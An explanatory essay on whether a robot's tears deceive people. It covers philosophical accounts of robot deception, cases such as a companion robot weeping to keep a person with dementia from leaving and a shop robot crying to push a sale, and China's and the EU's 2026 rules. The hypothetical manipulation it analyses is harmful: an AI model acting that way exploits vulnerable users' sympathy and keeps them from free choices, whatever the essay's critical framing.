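Whether a robot's tears deceive people depends on what they believe about the robot and what someone wants from them. The Shanghai demonstration was probably harmless in this respect, but the same tears could do real wrong in a care home or a shop. Neither China nor the European Union bans robot tears as such, but China's rules on humanlike AI, in force since July 2026, probably cover a companion robot that weeps to stop someone from leaving.

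The charge of deception has four premises:

1. Tears tell other people that someone is sad.
2. The robot is not sad.
3. Giving a false signal in order to influence people is deception.
4. Such deception is wrong.

If all four premises are true, anyone who builds a robot to influence people by weeping acts wrongly. The first two hold up well for a robot like the Yansyn-X2, at least outside a show, but the other two need qualification.

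### Whether tears signal sadness

People also weep from joy or when cutting onions, but this only slightly weakens the argument. The Yansyn-X2 shows a sad expression before the tear appears, and few observers would mistake the combination for joy.

The setting matters more to whether a robot's tears deceive. An actor who weeps as King Lear isn't claiming to be sad. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions that talking machines and computer games create to stage magic, where the audience knows there is a trick and enjoys looking for it. People who ask a robot to cry may likewise watch for the pump and take the tear only as a sign that the trick works.

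This defence holds only if the audience knows it is watching a performance. A small child may not know, and when a robot weeps in someone's home, nobody tells the people there that it is performing.

### Whether the robot might be sad after all

No report so far describes anything inside the Yansyn-X2 that functions as sadness. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher argues that critics of emotional robots look for the wrong kind of evidence. Danaher defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another being's feelings. On this view, a robot that behaved in every way as if it were sad would deserve the same response as a sad person. The view concerns only what people have good reason to believe, and does not claim that sadness is just behaviour.

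Danaher mainly argues that nobody can inspect another person's feelings directly, so people judge even a partner's love by what the partner says and does. Evidence about the brain does not override such judgements. Some people with hydrocephalus have much less brain tissue than usual but behave much like anyone else, and a brain scan would not persuade their friends that their feelings were fake.

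Danaher's standard is demanding because the behaviour has to be both complete and consistent. In Danaher's example, eyes painted on a robot do not show that it can see. The robot would also have to do things such as follow people with its gaze and describe their clothes. Similarly, one tear is poor evidence of sadness. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Yansyn-X2 would meet this standard, so the second premise stands even if the standard is accepted.

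A more capable robot might pass, and then the dispute would be harder to settle. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has described a "gaming problem", in which a system that learns from records of human behaviour can reproduce the signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything. This makes those signs weaker evidence. A programmer can, for example, make a pump produce a tear on any cue.

### Whether anyone is misled

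Researchers disagree about what makes a robot deceptive. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its design misleads people into taking it for a real human or animal. Andreas Matthias counts a robot as deceptive if it suggests a mental or emotional capacity it lacks. The tear in Shanghai would be deceptive by Matthias's definition but not by Sorell and Draper's, unless a spectator took the robot for a person.

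Sorell and Draper's definition is too narrow for this case. Someone can know that a robot is a machine and still believe it is unhappy, and a tear could produce that false belief.

Some people may feel sorry for the robot without believing even that. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that anyone who loves a robot pet as they would love a real one must be deceiving themselves, holding mistaken beliefs about it at a subconscious level. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, rejects the charge of sentimentality by comparing such feelings with responses to fiction. A reader can grieve for Anna Karenina without believing, even subconsciously, that she existed.

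Rodogno's comparison with fiction shows that Sparrow's inference is hasty, since strong feelings do not always depend on false beliefs. But the comparison works best when people don't act as though the story were real, as when readers feel for Anna Karenina without trying to help her. Someone who gives up an afternoon with friends because a robot would be sad alone is acting as though its sadness were real, and the comparison no longer helps.

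Yanxi, the robot's maker, could say that it wanted to entertain people and never meant them to believe anything false. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, focus on the person who is deceived, and on their view deception does not require intent. A moth's camouflage deceives birds although no moth planned it. Some people with dementia take a toy doll for a real baby, although its maker designed it for children to play with. On this view, the third premise does not need the words "in order to influence people". Intention still matters for blame, but a maker can also be to blame for careless mistakes. Sparrow holds that selling a robot may be wrong if the maker can foresee that people will form attachments based on false beliefs, even if it does not want them to.

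Danaher keeps purpose in the definition. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the usual expectations for that signal, and when this serves some further end of the robot or of a third party. Danaher then separates three kinds of deception:

- **External state deception** gives a false impression of the outside world, as when a shop robot claims that only one item is left.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. A tear that suggests sadness is the obvious example.
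- **Hidden state deception** conceals something that the robot really has or does, as when it looks away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording.

Danaher thinks imitated emotion is usually not deception, because of the argument from behaviour. He considers it much worse for a robot to hide a capacity, and a betrayal if someone treats the robot as a friend. Tears could help a robot do this if, for example, it wept with its owner over a divorce while sending a record of the conversation to an advertiser. The owner would have good reason to feel betrayed, especially by a companion whose seller promised that it "will never betray you".

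Danaher proposes the "Cyrano de Bergerac question" to find out who benefits. In Edmond Rostand's play, Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano writes for him. A person moved by a robot's tear should likewise ask whose wishes it serves. Even someone who rejects ethical behaviourism can use this question.

Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, raises a different worry about broad definitions. If every robot that acts as a companion is deceptive, a rule against deceptive design would condemn all such robots, whatever they do for people. One way to avoid this is to grade the deception. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose four levels:

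| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A robot vacuum cleaner | No deception to justify |
| 1 | A humanlike look or manner, with reminders that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" | Should be the norm |
| 2 | Aims of its own, but no feelings | An exercise coach that says it believes in the user | With a strong reason |
| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die", said to someone who is suicidal | Only in rare cases, such as when a life is at stake |

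A tear with a sad face belongs at level 3 because it amounts to a claim to have feelings, even if the robot does not speak. If a robot said "I am just a robot" and then wept, its words would be at level 1 and its face at level 3. Applied strictly, the framework would rule out the Shanghai demonstration. That seems too severe for a show, and the framework suits machines that people use or live with better than those on a stage.

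### When such deception is wrong

Sparrow (2002) appeals to a duty to see the world as it is, but calls this duty weak and accepts that some self-deception does people good. Sparrow and Sparrow make a stronger case against robots that provide emotional care in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They argue that most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. They cite Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give someone a convincing illusion of a better life, and say most people would refuse to enter it. A robot that comforts lonely people only by misleading them therefore fails to give them what they want. It also treats them as objects to manage, even if the aim is to make them happy.

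Sparrow and Sparrow also write that caring for someone can mean wiping away their tears or weeping with them. In their view, a being that does not understand human suffering and mortality cannot do this in the right way, however well it imitates the outward signs. They accept that this objection would disappear if robots came to have real feelings.

People often deceive each other out of kindness. Danaher cites an example from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, in which someone shows a friend a poem and the friend says that it must have taken a lot of work. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats pretended care from machines as a problem unless its benefits are large enough to outweigh the deception. The Sharkeys also accept that some illusions are harmless or helpful, and they judge each one by its effects. They worry about children who learn about friendship from a machine that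 never needs anything, and about families who visit an older relative less because a robot is there. They suggest that makers of robots for vulnerable people should have to show that the robots are safe and useful before selling them, much as drug companies do.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) also challenges Danaher's tolerance of imitated emotion, applying his categories to a small humanoid robot used with autistic children. It accepts that hidden capacities are probably the greatest danger but argues that imitated feeling may harm children more than adults. Over many sessions, a child may come to believe they are becoming friends with a machine that is incapable of friendship.

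Harm is the best general guide to whether a deceptive tear is wrong, because researchers can measure it and makers can reduce it, but it does not explain every wrong. If a robot's tear persuades someone to buy a cheap key ring, the harm is tiny, yet the seller has still exploited the buyer's sympathy to make a sale. The fourth premise is therefore too broad. A deceptive tear is wrong when it is likely to harm someone, or when it gets them to serve another person's interests in a way they would reject if they understood it.

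### Three cases

In a stage demonstration, a robot weeps in front of adults who know that it is a machine and who don't have to decide anything because of its tears. Sparrow does not object to robots as entertainment, and the Sharkeys point out that an informed audience can enjoy the illusion while asking how it works.

The presenter could still deceive the audience about the robot's abilities. If an engineer pressed a button to release the tear while the presenter said that the software had understood the conversation, spectators, and possibly investors, would be left with a false belief about the product. In that case, the presenter's claim would matter more than the tear. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* mentions robot displays that were clearly deceptive for the sake of publicity.

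A woman with dementia gets up to join the others for lunch. Her companion robot starts to weep, and she sits down again to comfort it.

Carers of people with dementia sometimes mislead them. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. They also cite Rebecca Dresser's ranking, in which distracting someone is easier to justify than lying to them, and an outright lie is a last resort to protect them from harm. Unlike the husband's lie, which made a parting less painful, the robot's tear makes parting more painful and does not protect the woman from anything.

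Suppose instead that she was about to walk out into the snow at night. Keeping her inside would be a good reason to mislead her, and even Babel and colleagues might allow it if her life were in danger. But the robot could keep her just as safe, without upsetting her, by offering to play her favourite song and alerting a nurse.

The woman might not believe the robot was sad. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of social robots and people with dementia, and found too little evidence to say which features of a robot mislead them. But if she regularly misses meals or visits to stay with the crying robot, its tears harm her whatever she believes.

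A customer decides not to buy a coat, and the shop robot that has been helping her begins to cry. The Cyrano question is easy to answer here, because the tears serve the shop's interest in making the sale.

The customer may know that the robot feels nothing and buy the coat because other shoppers are staring. In that case the shop has pressured her without deceiving her, and the four premises do not explain what it did wrong. If she feels sorry for the robot, as the experiments on robots' tears and pleas suggest some people would, the shop has deceived her as well. Danaher's defence of imitated emotion would not help the shop, because a robot that acts heartbroken over a coat and then cheerful with the next customer is not behaving consistently.

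### China's rules on humanlike AI

China has rules specifically for AI that forms emotional bonds with people, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The regulator and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*.

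The rules apply to services for the public in China that use AI to imitate a person's character, ways of thinking and style of communication, in continuous emotional interaction with users. The main duties are these:

- **Safety checks.** Providers have to assess the safety of a service and report to the provincial regulator before launch. They have to do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.
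- **Protection of minors.** Services must not give minors content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, as People’s Government of Hunan Province's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026) reports.
- **Protection of older people and personal data.** 环球网's *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* lists both among providers' duties.
- **Honesty and freedom to leave.** The draft required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI, and barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to stop. It also prohibited "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. The final version keeps the duties to inform users and let them leave, as well as a ban on emotional manipulation.

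The measures probably cover the software inside a robot, although their definition does not mention robots. The draft covered "products or services" that interact through text, images, audio, video and similar means. The final definition, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, refers only to services, drops the list of media and adds the word "continuous". A service can meet that definition whether it runs on a robot or a phone. Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a law professor quoted by 环球网, describes these services as imitating people's language, expressions and behaviour, which fits a robot's face well.

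Other policies cover the robot's body. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, discuss the measures alongside new procedures for AI ethics reviews and a national system of standards for humanoid robots, which deals with physical safety and responsibility. They see these as layers of one framework that covers conversation, virtual characters and machines with bodies.

It may be hard to tell who has to comply with the measures if, for example, a robot maker licenses a language model from one company and sells the finished robot to a care home run by another. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for leaving the position of regulated parties unclear, and suggest separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also find the standard for identifying vulnerable people too simple, and propose considering mental condition. Protection based on age alone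 could miss a 50-year-old with early-onset dementia.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has no special category for humanlike companions. Three of its provisions matter for a crying robot, and they take effect on different dates.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and actual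 or likely significant harm, but not a deceptive technique. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as the face or voice. This excludes robots that only display sadness and robots that judge a person's sadness purely from the words in a transcript. A robot that also analyses tone of voice is covered, and Bug.hr and مصري describe the Yansyn-X2 as doing this.

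Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere they are legal but count as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it.

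**Disclosure.** Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious in the circumstances to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Under the Act's preamble, providers of systems meant for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability should take those people's needs into account. The duty covers only the fact that the system is AI, so a robot that introduces itself as a machine and then sheds tears can comply even if its owner concludes that machines have feelings.

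All of this applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines partly by their ability to infer from their input how to produce an output. A robot that runs a stored crying routine when an engineer presses a button would probably fall outside the Act, but the Act would cover it if a language model were added to determine when it cries.

### How the rules apply to the three cases

The table assumes that each robot uses AI and operates where the relevant law applies. The answers are interpretations of the rules, since no court has ruled on any of the three.

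| Case | China's measures | EU bans on manipulation and exploitation | EU duty to disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage demonstration | Probably do not apply to one short exchange | Not broken, as no harmful decision follows | Little to add if the robot is obviously a machine |
| Companion robot and a person with dementia | Probably apply, and the tear probably breaks the duty to let users leave | Possibly broken, if significant harm is likely | Applies, in a form that she can understand |
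| Shop robot | Probably do not apply to ordinary customer service | Probably not broken by a small purchase | Applies unless it is obvious |

The Chinese measures concern the obstruction itself, so the companion robot could violate them with one tear at the wrong moment. The EU's ban requires significant harm, and a single late lunch would hardly qualify. A regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as missed medication or growing isolation from other people, but would not have to show that the robot's maker intended the effect.

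The Chinese and EU rules largely do not apply to the shop robot. China's measures exclude services without continuous emotional interaction, such as customer service, according to Latham & Watkins. A shop could lose that exemption if its robot remembered regular customers and chatted with them about their lives. In the EU, a shop that used a robot to infer customers' emotions from their voices would have to tell them. The EU ban on emotion recognition at work covers only the shop's staff. The shop could break that ban if the robot also analysed sales assistants' voices in this way, even if the robot never cried.

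An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, comes closer to covering the shop's tactic. It prohibits traders from explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer does not buy. A robot that said it would lose its job unless the customer bought the coat would test that rule directly. A robot that only wept would tell her nothing explicitly, so a court would have to decide whether the tear broke the directive's more general bans on misleading and aggressive selling.
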